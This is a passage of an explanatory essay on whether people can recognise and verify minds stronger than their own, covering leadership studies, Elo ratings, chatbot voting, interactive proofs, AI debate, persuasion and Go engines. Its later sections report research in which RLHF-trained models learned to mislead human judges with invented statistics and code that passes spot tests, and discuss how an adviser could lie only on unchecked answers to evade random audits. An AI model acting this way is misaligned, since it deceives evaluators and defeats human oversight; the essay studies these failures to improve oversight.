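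|---|---|---|---|
| 108 | 38.3% | 30.9% | 7 |
| 119 | 30.8% | 11.8% | 19 |
| 132 | 13.6% | 2.3% | 11 |
| 148 | 2.1% | 0.1% | 2 |

The difference is greatest at an IQ of about 119. Someone with an IQ of 148 has very few rivals in the group, but hardly anyone can follow her. In the final version of the model, the best IQ for a leader rises with the group's average IQ.

To test this, Antonakis and his colleagues studied 379 middle managers, most of them from seven multinational companies. They collected ratings from 2,905 people who worked with the managers, mainly subordinates but also peers and bosses. The companies' personnel departments supplied the raters' names, so that managers could not choose people who admired them. The raters anonymously judged, among other things, whether the manager inspired people, set a strategy and helped others reach their goals. The researchers had IQ scores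 from a 12-minute test for 171 of the managers.

Ratings rose with intelligence up to an IQ of about 120 and then fell. The model had predicted a peak at 124, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The pattern appeared in eight of the ten kinds of leadership usually considered effective. It did not appear in the ineffective kinds, such as avoiding decisions, for which the researchers had expected the reverse pattern.

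The fall in ratings above the peak is less certain than the rise below it. The managers' average IQ was about 111, and if their scores were normally distributed, only about 40 of the 171 were above the peak and about ten were above 130. The fitted curve also explained only a few per cent of the variation in ratings.

We can learn little from the study about whether people recognise a superior intellect, because nobody asked the raters how intelligent their manager was. A subordinate might think her boss brilliant and still give him low marks because he never explains what he wants. The researchers did not measure the raters' intelligence either. They assumed the average subordinate had an IQ of about 106, based on figures for clerical workers, so we don't know whether the people who gave a clever manager low ratings were less clever than he was.

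The study also did not measure how well the managers performed. The subtitle of Scientific American's *Why People Dislike Really Smart Leaders* therefore goes beyond this evidence in claiming that people rate leaders with IQs above 120 as less effective "regardless of actual performance". The article also mentions earlier research in which groups with smarter leaders did better by objective measures.

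The most popular leaders are not always the ones who perform best. Antonakis and colleagues cite research on American presidents in which estimates of a president's intelligence correlated fairly strongly (0.55) with historians' ratings of his performance, although the brightest presidents had won by the narrowest margins. They quote a remark from 1969 that "the crowd prefers to be ill-governed by people it can understand." The correlation may overstate the link between intelligence and performance, since a president whom historians admire may also get a generous estimate of his intellect. But voters who choose a less intelligent candidate may know that he is less intelligent and want something else from a president.

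Organisations sometimes put exceptionally clever people in charge. A 2015 study found that people in the top 1% of intelligence are over-represented among the chief executives of America's 500 largest companies. The people who appoint them may rely on results or on degrees from selective universities, which they can assess without following everything the candidate says.

### When the judge has gaps too

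A test with right answers is a better way to study recognition than a leadership rating. Dunning (2011), in *The Dunning–Kruger Effect*, argues that people who lack expertise make mistakes, and that the same lack stops them from noticing those mistakes or seeing that other people have chosen more wisely.

In 1999 the psychologists David Dunning and Justin Kruger gave students a grammar test. Several weeks later they invited back the top and bottom quarters and asked them to mark five other students' tests. The weaker students were worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. This is unsurprising, since someone who doesn't know a rule of grammar can't easily see when another person has broken it.

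A poor judge may still be able to rank two people correctly, even when the better one knows far more than she does. Suppose a judge is right about only 60% of yes-or-no questions, and she scores candidates by how often they agree with her. A candidate who is right 90% of the time will agree with her on 58% of the questions, while one who guesses will agree on 50%. After 400 questions, the better candidate should have about 232 points and the other about 200, and the judge will rank them correctly about 99 times in 100.

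This works only if the judge's mistakes are unrelated to the candidates'. If she believes that "between you and I" is correct, she will mark down everyone who writes "between you and me". More questions of the same kind would only make her more confident in the wrong ranking.

Real judges often have gaps of this kind. Dunning describes a study in which first-year nursing students dressed a wound and then watched a video of themselves with an instructor. The students saw about three mistakes on average, while the instructors saw more than six. The students caught 92% of the glove errors their instructors noticed, but only 15% of the swab errors. They would probably judge two nurses who were equally careful with gloves to be about equally good, even if one kept contaminating the wound with swabs.

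In a 2005 paper, Dunning and Deanna Caputo studied what people miss in their own performance. They asked participants to find words in a four-by-four grid of letters, as in the game Boggle, and rate how well they had done. Some grids contained many more words than others, but participants took no account of how many they had missed. Once the researchers told them the number, they were quite willing to revise their ratings. Psychology graduate students also lowered their opinion of their own skills after learning which flaws they had overlooked in the methods of four studies, except for the skills they used in their own research.

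Caputo and Dunning's results suggest how people might identify a better player, though the study did not test this. A Boggle player who finds 12 of 30 possible words doesn't know how many she missed. When an opponent reads out a longer list, she can find each word on the grid and see that the opponent did better. She still doesn't know how many words they both missed, so she can tell that her opponent is stronger but not how far the opponent is from perfect.

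The best-known result in this area concerns how people rate themselves, and critics think much of it may be a statistical effect. According to Fortune (2023), the bottom quarter in Dunning and Kruger's logic test averaged 10 of 20 questions right and the top quarter averaged 17, but both groups guessed they had got about 14. If everyone makes the same middling guess, low scorers will overestimate themselves and high scorers will underestimate themselves, whether or not low scorers are especially bad at noticing their errors.

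Luck can produce the same pattern. A student who usually gets 12 questions right, and says so, will look overconfident if she has a bad day and gets 10. The encyclopaedia article *Dunning–Kruger effect* gives another possible explanation, which is that people generally tend to think they are better than average. These criticisms matter more for self-ratings than for the grammar experiment, in which students marked other people's tests.

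A later review, *On Identifying Human Capital*, concludes from this research that most people judging expertise have flawed expertise themselves, so they fail to recognise genius in others and have trouble identifying the best advice. That is plausible when a judge has only her own opinion of each answer to go on, as when a manager must choose between two untested plans. A chess player also has the results of her games, and losing gives her evidence that her opponent is stronger.

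### What a losing streak reveals

Chess organisations measure strength with a system named after the physicist Arpad Elo. Each player has a rating, and the difference between two ratings predicts how a game between them will go. If the stronger player is D points ahead, her expected score is

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. With a gap of 400 points, 10^(−400/400) is 0.1, so the expected score is 1/1.1, or about 0.91. A gap of 800 points gives 0.99, and a gap of 1,200 gives 0.999.

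After losing ten games in a row to the engine, the novice can be almost sure that it is better than she is. If there were no draws, she would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of losing all ten to an equal opponent.

But those ten losses hardly help her to tell how much better it is. She would probably lose all ten whether the gap was 800 points or 1,200. With a gap of 800, she would win about one game in a hundred, so her chance of losing 300 in a row would be about 5%. After a run that long, she could reasonably conclude that the gap is larger.

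For each further 400 points, she would need about ten times as many straight losses. She would need about 3,000 to rule out a gap of 1,200 points, and about 30,000 to rule out 1,600. At ten games a day, 30,000 games would take her more than eight years. An engine could become vastly stronger during that time, and she would see only that she kept losing.

People can therefore tell that someone is stronger than they are, at least where there are clear results, so Schopenhauer was wrong about that. But he was close to right that they can't tell how much stronger. The novice can't tell from her own games whether an opponent is far beyond her or even further.

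Other players can help the novice measure the engine's lead. Suppose a club player is 400 points above her, a master is 400 above the club player, and the engine is 400 above the master. At each step the weaker player should win about nine games in a hundred, which is often enough to measure the gap. If each pair plays 100 games, adding the three measured gaps will usually give the engine's lead over the novice to within about 200 points of the true 1,200. This takes 300 games, as many as she would have to lose to the engine directly just to rule out a gap of 800.

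She now depends on other people's results, but she can check some of them herself, because she recognises checkmate as well as a master does. The chain can continue past the best human players through weaker engines. It breaks only if there is a wide gap in strength with no player in it, or if results between neighbours in the chain do not predict results between players further apart. If a master knew a trick that beat this engine, for example, his results would make the engine look weaker than it is.

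Society has similar chains outside chess. A patient may not be able to tell a competent surgeon from a great one, but other surgeons can, and the patient can learn their opinion. If people can follow only those a little above them, as Simonton's model assumes, these chains could still connect them with much stronger minds. But opinions are less reliable than checkmates. If each of three judges has a 90% chance of being right about the next person up, and their errors are independent, the chance that all three are right is only about 73%. Recording how many of each surgeon's patients recover would make the chain more reliable.

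### Votes on chatbots

Some public rankings of chatbots use arithmetic similar to Elo's. A visitor types a question, reads answers from two anonymous chatbots, and votes for the better answer. The vote counts as a win for the chosen chatbot over the other.

A vote between chatbots resembles a chess game, but the weaker judge's opinion decides the vote, whereas a novice can lose at chess without understanding why. The votes measure which answers visitors prefer on the questions they choose to ask, which is useful to a company that wants people to like its product. They measure ability well only if visitors can tell which answer is better.

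Suppose one chatbot answers every medical question correctly and another gets every one wrong, but they write equally well. If voters can see the difference on only one question in ten, and pick at random on the other nine, the better chatbot will get 55% of the votes. By Elo's formula, that is a lead of only about 35 points, which in chess would mean the two players were almost evenly matched.

Collecting more votes would not make the gap look larger, because even a million votes would only measure the better chatbot's 55% share more precisely. Better judges would reveal more of the gap. If doctors could see the difference in half the questions, the same chatbot would get 75% of their votes, a lead of about 190 points. Even the doctors would understate the gap, and harder questions would make them understate it more.

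Voters can also rank the worse chatbot higher. Suppose one chatbot is always right and its rival is always wrong, but voters can tell which is right on only one question in ten. On the other questions, they choose the rival 60% of the time because it sounds more confident. The better chatbot then gets all the votes on the questions voters can judge and 40% of the rest. This gives it 46% of the votes overall, so it ranks below its rival.

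These figures are invented for an extreme case, and many chatbot answers are easier to judge. Someone who asks for a computer program can run both versions to see which works, and someone who asks for directions to the station can follow them. The vote then depends partly on what happened in the world, as a chess result does, so a weak judge can keep telling strong chatbots apart for much longer. But when both programs work, the judge again prefers one for its style, even if an expert could see that the other would be much easier to repair.

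### Stronger at what?

Elo ratings measure a single skill, and Kevin Kelly denies that minds in general can be ranked this way. In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (The Technium), he points out that nobody has evidence for ranking a parrot, a dolphin, a horse, a squirrel and an octopus by intelligence. A squirrel can remember the locations of several thousand acorns for years, which no person could do, but its mind is weaker than ours in other ways.

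Kelly also thinks engineers will always face trade-offs, so a mind that does everything will never do each thing as well as a specialised one. He compares this with physical work. After 200 years of industry, machines as a group can outdo people at running, lifting and cutting, but no single machine can beat an average person at everything that person does. This is a reasonable guess about minds, but not a proof, because software can combine abilities more easily than physical machines can.

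The philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel make a more careful version of the argument in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in various environments. There are many possible goals and environments, and they see no objective way to weight them. Any formula for a single score would have a rival that was about as plausible but gave a very different answer.

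For example, suppose a machine scores 90 out of 100 for mathematics, 90 for translation and 20 for planning, while a person scores 50, 50 and 60. If the three count equally, the machine has the higher average, about 67 to 53. If planning counts for more than half of the total, the person is ahead. Two observers who agree about every score could therefore disagree about which mind is greater, because they weight the skills differently.

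The choice of problems matters as much as the weights. Yampolskiy (2021) argues in *On the Differences between Human and Machine Intelligence* that if we averaged performance over all possible problems, a machine combining the abilities of 2020's AI systems would already outperform any individual person, though perhaps not humanity as a whole. But few people would call such a machine the greater intellect for this reason, because most possible problems are ones that nobody has.

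People can still recognise that a machine is better at something in particular. An observer can correctly say that the imaginary machine above is much better than the person at mathematics and much worse at planning, however anyone weights those abilities. An overall ranking is difficult only when a machine has a mixed record, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect most AI systems to have one.

They call such minds "strange" because their strengths and weaknesses do not follow the pattern familiar in people. A person's IQ score may be a fair guide to some of their other abilities, but we can't assume that the same is true of a machine's score. A judge who relies on her experience of people may therefore overrate a machine that does well in the test, or underrate one that confuses a strawberry with a toy poodle, since that mistake would suggest a serious impairment in a person.

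Some apparent blunders even reflect an ability that the judge lacks. Researchers can change a photograph so slightly that people see no difference, yet a program that had identified the object correctly now gives it an absurd label. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* describes experiments, published in 2019, which found that such programs were responding consistently to features of the image that people can't see. Many critics took these mistakes as proof that the programs understand nothing, but they were wrong to think that the programs were responding to nothing. The programs still haven't outdone their critics, because the label is wrong for anyone who wants to know what is in the photograph.

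People may also fail to look for abilities they do not have. Yampolskiy compares them to a drunkard who searches for his keys under a street lamp because the light is better there. Intelligence tests contain only tasks that people can do, since a test that everyone failed would be useless for comparing them. A mind with extraordinary abilities of other kinds could take all of these tests without revealing those abilities.

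His own examples suggest that this is not a permanent barrier. In one, a program predicts people's sex, age and smoking status from photographs of the back of the eye, which he thinks no unaided person could learn to do well. A researcher who sees nothing relevant in the photographs can still compare the predictions with the patients' records, just as the colour-blind man can check the mark inside his sock. But she first has to think of using the program to predict these things.

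## Can someone who does not understand an answer still check it?

When nobody already knows the right answer, people have to check a new one directly. Fortunately, this is often much easier than finding it.

The number 8,051 is the product of two primes. Finding them by trying each prime in turn takes 23 attempts, but confirming that they are 83 and 97 takes only one multiplication. The difference grows enormously with longer numbers. No known method would let today's computers factor a typical 600-digit product of two large primes, but a laptop could multiply those primes together in a tiny fraction of a second. If a superintelligence found the factors by a method no human could follow, we could still be sure they were right by multiplying them.

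Other answers are harder to check. If a chess engine evaluates a position as a forced win for White, the full evidence is a tree of moves and replies too large for anyone to read. A judge can sometimes do better by asking questions than by trying to read all the evidence.

### Catching a liar with a coin

In 1985 the computer scientists Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced the interactive proof, in which a prover tries to convince a verifier that a claim is true. The prover may have immense computing power but might lie, and the verifier has little time but can ask unpredictable questions. An honest prover must be able to convince the verifier of a true claim, and no prover, however clever, may have more than a small chance of convincing her of a false one.

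The colour-blind man who tested his friend with two socks used the same idea. In the usual version, he has two balls. He holds one in each hand, puts his hands behind his back and secretly tosses a coin to decide whether to swap the balls. Then he shows them to his friend again and asks whether he swapped them.

If she can see a difference, she will be right every time. If the balls are identical, she can only guess, so her chance of passing is one in two for one round, one in four for two rounds, and one in 1,048,576 for twenty.

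Greater intelligence would not help her cheat. If the balls were identical, a superintelligence that could not see or predict the coin would have the same one in two chance of guessing correctly as a child. But the test shows only that she can tell the balls apart, and she might be using a scratch to do it. The man has also checked her claim without coming to understand it, because he still does not know what red looks like.

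In 1990 Adi Shamir, building on work by several other computer scientists, proved that interactive proofs can settle a surprisingly large class of questions, known as PSPACE. It contains every yes-or-no question that a computer could answer using memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as its square or cube. The computation may take longer than the age of the universe. One such question is whether the first player can force a win in a board game that must end within a limited number of moves.

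The method turns the question into claims about formulas, which the verifier tests at random points. For example, a prover might claim that (x + 3)(x + 5) always equals x² + 9x + 10. The verifier can test this without doing any algebra. She picks a random number, say 7, and finds that the first expression gives 120 and the second 122, so the claim is false. The expressions are equal only when x is 5, so if she picks at random from the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000, she has a one in a thousand chance of missing the false claim.

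The formulas in Shamir's procedure are far too big for the verifier to calculate even at one point, so she has to ask the prover for that value too. If the prover lied at the start, it must then tell another lie about a slightly simpler formula, unless it gets very lucky. This continues until it has to lie about a formula that she can calculate herself.

The theorem applies only if someone can state the question exactly. A verifier could use it to check whether White can force a win, but not whether a government should raise the pension age, because no formula defines a good pension policy. Mathematical theorems can be stated exactly, which is why a computer can check a formal proof in a language such as Lean. Even when the question is exact, there may be no suitable prover, because in the hardest cases an honest prover would need an impossible amount of computing power.

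### Two advocates and one judge

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed a method that might also work for less exact questions. Two equally capable AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a less capable person or program decides which is right.

Chess shows how someone who does not understand an answer might still check it. If two engines give different answers about whether White can force a win, a novice can have the one that answered yes play White and the other play Black. If both play perfectly, White will win exactly when the yes answer is correct. The novice only has to follow one game and recognise checkmate.

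With perfect debaters, a judge with limited time can settle any question in PSPACE. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) shows that she does not need to read the whole debate. The amount she must read grows only with the logarithm of the question's length, so making the question a thousand times longer adds a small, fixed amount to her reading.

When a question can't be stated exactly, theorists replace the final calculation with a person's opinion. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) lets the procedure consult human judgement on particular questions, but as rarely as possible. The debaters might break a claim about pensions into hundreds of smaller claims, and a person would rule on the one they disagreed about. This works only if people judge the small claims reliably. A dishonest debater might also spread an error across so many steps of a long argument that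 its opponent could not point to where it went wrong.

### How real judges have done

The early experiments on debate had mixed results. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) summarises two from 2024. Khan and colleagues found that debates between stronger AI models helped weaker judges answer questions about a text that only the debaters could read. Kenton and colleagues found that judges who had the same information as the debaters did not consistently answer better with a debate than without one. The debaters in the first experiment may therefore have helped largely by quoting the hidden text.

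Carro and colleagues ran experiments in which 507 people judged claims about ten little-known scientific and technological developments. Each judge chose between a true and a false statement, read the AI's arguments and then chose again. Some judges read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, which each took three turns of up to 100 words. For comparison, other judges questioned a single AI adviser, which argued for the false statement as often as for the true one. The researchers also arranged for about half of the judges to start with a mistaken view of the topic.

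Judges who read a debate improved from 41.3% correct to 57.6%, while judges with a single adviser showed no real change (51.3% to 48.8%). This is encouraging for debate, but with roughly 90 people in the debate group, 57.6% is not clearly better than the 50% expected from guessing. Some of the improvement may have come from people who guessed badly at first and then guessed again.

A single persuasive adviser can do harm. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes an earlier study in which judges agreed more often with stronger advisers. Those advisers were often arguing for the wrong answer, so the judges became less accurate.

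Several weak judges can do better than one. When Carro and colleagues combined the votes of small groups and gave more weight to confident judges, the groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Confidence was a useful guide to accuracy, since judges who rated theirs at 75 or more out of 100 were right 74% of the time.

But judges also respond to things that have nothing to do with the truth. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, asked 369 people to judge AI debates about detective stories with known culprits. In most debates, one side used a manipulative style, such as needless jargon, logical fallacies or extra length. That side accused the real culprit in some debates and an innocent suspect in others. On average, verdicts shifted towards whichever side used the manipulative style. The study was too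 small to show which tricks worked, and the researchers had kept only debates in which the trick swayed at least one AI judge, so ordinary rhetoric may have less effect.

Judges seem to benefit most when a critic gives them something they can test. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had strong AI models solve programming and logic problems, and had weaker models judge whether each solution was correct. In the baseline, the judge saw only the solver's defence of its own work. Adding a critic helped in three of the five pairings of models, by 7 to 16 points out of 100, mostly because the judge accepted fewer wrong solutions. A critic could, for instance, name an input on which a program would fail, and the judge could then work through that case.

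In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions, and the judge tended to rely on the critic's word instead of checking it. Further rounds of argument after the first objection made no measurable difference in any pairing.

Very weak judges may find any kind of argument hard to follow. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) tested a procedure in which two AI advisers resolve their disagreement step by step until they reach a consensus. Compared with debate, this improved the results of the weakest AI judges by 6.3% on average but made stronger judges slightly worse. There is also a danger that advisers who share a mistake, or a reason to mislead, will agree on a wrong answer.

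### Approval without correctness

A judge's weaknesses matter more if a system learns from her verdicts. Companies train chatbots partly by reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rate the chatbot's answers, a second program learns to predict their ratings, and the chatbot learns to produce answers that this program scores highly. If people sometimes approve of wrong answers that sound right, the chatbot may learn to give such answers.

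Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with questions about long stories and with programming problems. They asked 35 experienced readers to judge answers about the stories in three minutes each, and ten students who knew the programming language to judge programs in ten minutes each. The training raised the share of answers that people approved by between 6 and 14 percentage points but hardly changed how many were correct. People became much more likely to accept the wrong ones:

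| What the model learned from | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|
| Story questions, scored by a program trained on judgements of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Story questions, scored by a program trained on general chatbot votes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming problems, scored by two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After training, the model supported wrong answers with invented statistics and more consistent arguments. It also wrote tangled programs that passed the few tests people tried but failed others. The students spent slightly longer on these programs than on those it wrote before training and still made more mistakes.

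However, the experiment had serious flaws. ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* reports that the training software cut the stories so short that about 86–88% of the questions could not be answered from the remaining text. The program that scored the answers was given none of the story. The model therefore had little chance to learn to answer correctly, and learned to give answers that sounded correct instead. When the critics reran one of the three settings with full stories and a newer model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, but they did not repeat the part with human judges.

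*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF* includes a reply from the original researchers, who say that developers often cut long texts and that real evaluators do not have time to check long documents either. The critics accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead.

The critics are probably right that we can learn little from these error rates about how large companies train their chatbots. But one of the flaws could also arise with a superior intellect. A public that could not tell whether the intellect's answers were true would be like the scoring program that never saw the story, and would reward whatever sounded best. Unlike the model in the experiment, though, a superior intellect would often know the right answer, and it would not need to mislead people when the truth was as convincing as a falsehood.

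*Machine Bullshit* (2025) also found that training a model on human feedback increased both approval and misleading language. Evaluators gave top marks to more than 80% of the trained model's answers. In one of the tests, empty rhetoric, unverified claims, weasel words and true but misleading statements all became more common.

Training models by having them debate each other may help. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports that models trained this way kept their accuracy, while accuracy eventually collapsed under ordinary training with feedback from an AI judge. The researchers used questions with known answers, and it is unclear whether the method would work without them.

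### What persuasion tells the listener

By 2026 AI models could argue more persuasively than skilled people, at least in writing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) analysed 18,978 online conversations with 6,923 people. In most of them, a person or an AI model tried to change the participant's view of a British policy question, and the participant rated their agreement on a 100-point scale before and afterwards. The researchers did not tell participants whether they were talking to a person or an AI model.

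The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation. The debaters moved people by 8.3 points, and the AI models moved them by 4.6 points more. Professional canvassers did slightly worse than the debaters, and the AI models beat the canvassers by 5.9 points. In a separate experiment, participants could donate some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, and those who had talked to an AI model gave about 15 pence more on average than those who had talked to a canvasser.

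The models won largely by writing faster. They replied almost instantly with about 294 words, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. The models did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching when the researchers limited them to human speed and length. Their advantage looks more like Bostrom's speed superintelligence than deeper insight.

People changed their views more when their partner made more factual claims, whether or not those claims were accurate. The correlation between the share of claims that were inaccurate and people's sense that their partner had made things up was only 0.05, so they could barely tell when they were being misled. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), honest persuaders made people's answers more accurate and deceptive ones made them less accurate. AI models had a somewhat larger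 effect than humans in both directions.

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. But the public often has to decide within weeks, and an AI model could talk to the same person every day.

This makes persuasion a poor test of truth. Imagine an adviser that is right half the time, and a public that accepts 80% of its right answers and 70% of its wrong ones. Only about 53% of the accepted answers will be right, hardly better than the 50% the public would get by accepting everything. If people had a test that still passed 80% of the right answers but only 20% of the wrong ones, 80% of the answers they accepted would be right. A more eloquent adviser would not produce this improvement, because eloquence also helps wrong answers gain acceptance.

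### Choosing whom to trust

Most of the time people do not check answers. A patient who takes an antibiotic has not read the clinical trials. She defers to her doctor, who defers to researchers and regulators, and she would be foolish to wait until she understood the chemistry.

People who can't judge an expert's answer usually judge the expert instead. They may look at how well she replies to her critics, what qualifications she has, whether other experts agree with her, what she stands to gain and how often she has been right before. The experiments on persuasion are good reason to put little weight on how well she argues. Qualifications are more useful, but they depend on examiners who can tell good work from bad, and a superior intellect might have no competent examiners except on questions whose answers people can check.

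Agreement between experts is good evidence if they reached their views separately. If three experts are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority will be right about 90% of the time. Three copies of the same AI model may all make the same mistake, in which case the second and third add no evidence.

Carro and colleagues found something similar when they had panels of AI judges discuss debates. In panels of seven that mixed different models, accuracy rose from 58.3% to 64.3%. When all seven judges were copies of one model, accuracy fell slightly, and judges in the minority gave up right answers more often than wrong ones. A society that consulted ten AI systems would therefore want to know whether the same company had trained them all.

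A record of past success is usually the best evidence, but it can mislead when an adviser knows which answers people will check, because it could answer those honestly and lie about the rest. People can make this harder by checking at random, just as the colour-blind man tosses a coin. If they investigate 5% of the adviser's answers and it cannot predict which, it has about a 0.6% chance of getting away with 100 lies. But it has a 95% chance of getting away with one, so random checks work well against habitual dishonesty but would probably miss a single lie about something important.

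Whether it is reasonable to defer also depends on what happens if the adviser is wrong. A driver can sensibly follow a navigation program through an unfamiliar town, because it has usually been right before and a wrong turn will delay her by only ten minutes. If the same program recommended releasing a chemical to cool the planet, its excellent record on roads would be almost no evidence that it was right, and the damage might be irreversible by the time anyone could see that it was wrong.

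## Can people learn from a machine that outplays them?

Chess and Go offer good evidence because the machines' superiority is undisputed and players have had years to study how the machines play. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, trying to surround territory and each other's stones. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google's AI company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, who had won 18 international titles, by four games to one in Seoul. A year later it won all three of its games against Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player.

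### Move 37

In the second game against Lee, AlphaGo played its 37th move in a fairly open area on the right of the board. According to Google Arts & Culture, one commentator rechecked his screens in case there had been a mistake. Almost all the commentators said that no human would play there. *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* (Dean, 2026) reports that the engineers examined the program and put the chance of a human choosing the move at 1 in 10,000. Lee took more than 12 minutes to reply and lost the game. He had thought AlphaGo merely calculated probabilities, but this move changed his mind: "Surely, AlphaGo is creative."

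Go players came to understand the move. *‘알파고 아버지’가 꼽은 전설의 수 ‘37수’*, an article in the Korean newspaper 경향신문 on the match's tenth anniversary, describes it as a "shoulder hit", a standard way to restrain an opponent's position before it grows. The technique was familiar, but nobody would have used it at that point in the game. People first thought the move was an error and later concluded that it had decided the result. This counts against Li's use of the move as evidence that some ideas are too complex for people to reach in simple steps.

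People can easily find reasons for a move after it has won. A comment in the online discussion *what was so great about move 37* suggests that people stretched words like "creativity" to fit whatever AlphaGo had done. If AlphaGo had lost, the same commentators might have explained why the move was bad. Whether players now make better moves of their own is a better test of understanding than whether they can explain AlphaGo's.

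### Seventy years of professional games

*Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021, all from the first 60 moves of their games. For each position, KataGo, a freely available superhuman program, chose its own move and estimated the chance of winning after each of the two moves. The professional's score was 100 minus the difference in percentage points. If KataGo's move gave a 55% chance of winning and the professional's gave 52%, the professional scored 97.

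Scores changed comparatively little for 66 years, then rose markedly after 2016 and 2017, when AlphaGo beat Lee and other superhuman programs appeared. The average rise was about 0.6 percentage points per move. Each player makes 30 of the first 60 moves, so if the gains simply added up, they would total about 18 percentage points. That would turn an even game into one that a player from the later period wins about 68% of the time.

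Players also departed from known sequences earlier in the game. The researchers identified each game's first move that created a sequence not found in any earlier game in their database. Before superhuman programs, these novel moves scored about 0.6 points lower than other moves. Afterwards they scored only about 0.1 lower.

TuesdayBornWhale (2025), a competitive Go player, argues from the same data in the blog post *Can superhuman AI help us improve?* that AI has had a minimal impact on human performance. This view has some merit, because KataGo's estimates describe what would happen if a player as strong as KataGo finished the game. A move it rates highly may lead a person into a position she can't handle, so my sum of 18 points is probably too high.

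Some of the improvement could also come from memory, since a professional might memorise KataGo's favourite openings without understanding them. To test this, Shin and colleagues removed the human moves that matched KataGo's choice, about 40% of the total, and the rest still showed a similar improvement. They also found that players improved between moves 21 and 50, although 99% of games had left every known sequence by move 21. Players also gave better replies when an opponent had just departed from KataGo's preferred line, where a memorised sequence stops being useful.

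This is good evidence that players did more than memorise whole openings, but weaker evidence against memorisation in general, because a position can be new as a whole and still contain a familiar pattern in one corner. A player who has memorised how KataGo handles that pattern can use the knowledge in thousands of new games. Shin and colleagues conclude only that memorisation cannot be the sole explanation, and they do not estimate how much of the improvement it accounts for.

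How much players learn from the machine seems to depend on how they study it. An earlier paper, *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020), suggests that seeing an AI's moves alone may not help people much, whereas seeing its reasoning does. Since 2017, players have been able to run superhuman programs themselves. A professional can try a different move and follow the program's replies until she sees why her move fails, which she could not learn from the record of AlphaGo's games against Lee.

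Newer research suggests that professionals have changed how they play, but that a large gap remains. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the unsettled parts of the board depend on one another in games from 1980 to 2026. The researchers had KataGo predict who would control each point at the end, added a stone at random, and recorded which groups and areas changed together. Where these links are strong, a player can't deal with fights one at a time.

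Modern professionals accept more of these tangled positions than their predecessors did, and nearly as many as some engines do. But their error rate in evenly balanced games rises steadily as the fights accumulate, while the engines' rate seems to stay low. Beginners produce even more tangled boards by fighting everywhere at once, so a tangled board is not in itself a sign of skill.

The paper's title also slightly overstates AI's role. The change was fastest between 2016 and 2019, but it began around 2008, eight years before AlphaGo beat Lee. Go programs had started to improve by 2008 but were still weaker than professionals, so some of the change may have had other causes.

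### Teaching new ideas to world champions

Go players learned what they could from the engines' games and analysis. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) took the more ambitious approach of looking inside the chess program AlphaZero for ideas that people did not have and trying to teach them to grandmasters. AlphaZero had learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, had already found that its network represented many familiar human concepts.

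Schut and colleagues assumed that a concept corresponds to a list of weights on the network's internal numbers. To find one, they compared a continuation that AlphaZero preferred with worse ones it had considered, and looked for weights that gave the preferred continuation a higher total at each step. Suppose the network had only three internal numbers, with values of 3, 1 and 5 in the preferred continuation and 3, 4 and 2 in a worse one. Weights of 0, 0 and 1 give totals of 5 and 2, so the third number alone might represent the idea behind the preferred continuation. The real layers had 16,384 numbers each, and the method kept most weights at zero to leave out irrelevant information.

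This produced many candidate concepts, including some that people already knew and some that applied to only one position. To find the useful ones, the researchers tried teaching each concept to an earlier version of AlphaZero, which chose the same move as the finished version in fewer than a fifth of the positions that illustrated the concept. They trained the earlier version on some of those positions and tested it on others. They kept a concept only if the earlier version learned more from these examples than from random positions in AlphaZero's games. This removed 97.6% of the candidates.

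The researchers next filtered for novelty. They tried to reconstruct each remaining concept from patterns in AlphaZero's games and from the same number of patterns in grandmasters' games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's patterns consistently gave the closer match, which removed another 27.1%. A concept that passed was probably unusual in human play, though someone may still have thought of it before.

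Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then took part in the experiment. Each tried to solve a set of puzzles based on three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Solved before seeing AlphaZero's solutions | Solved afterwards, on new puzzles |
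|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

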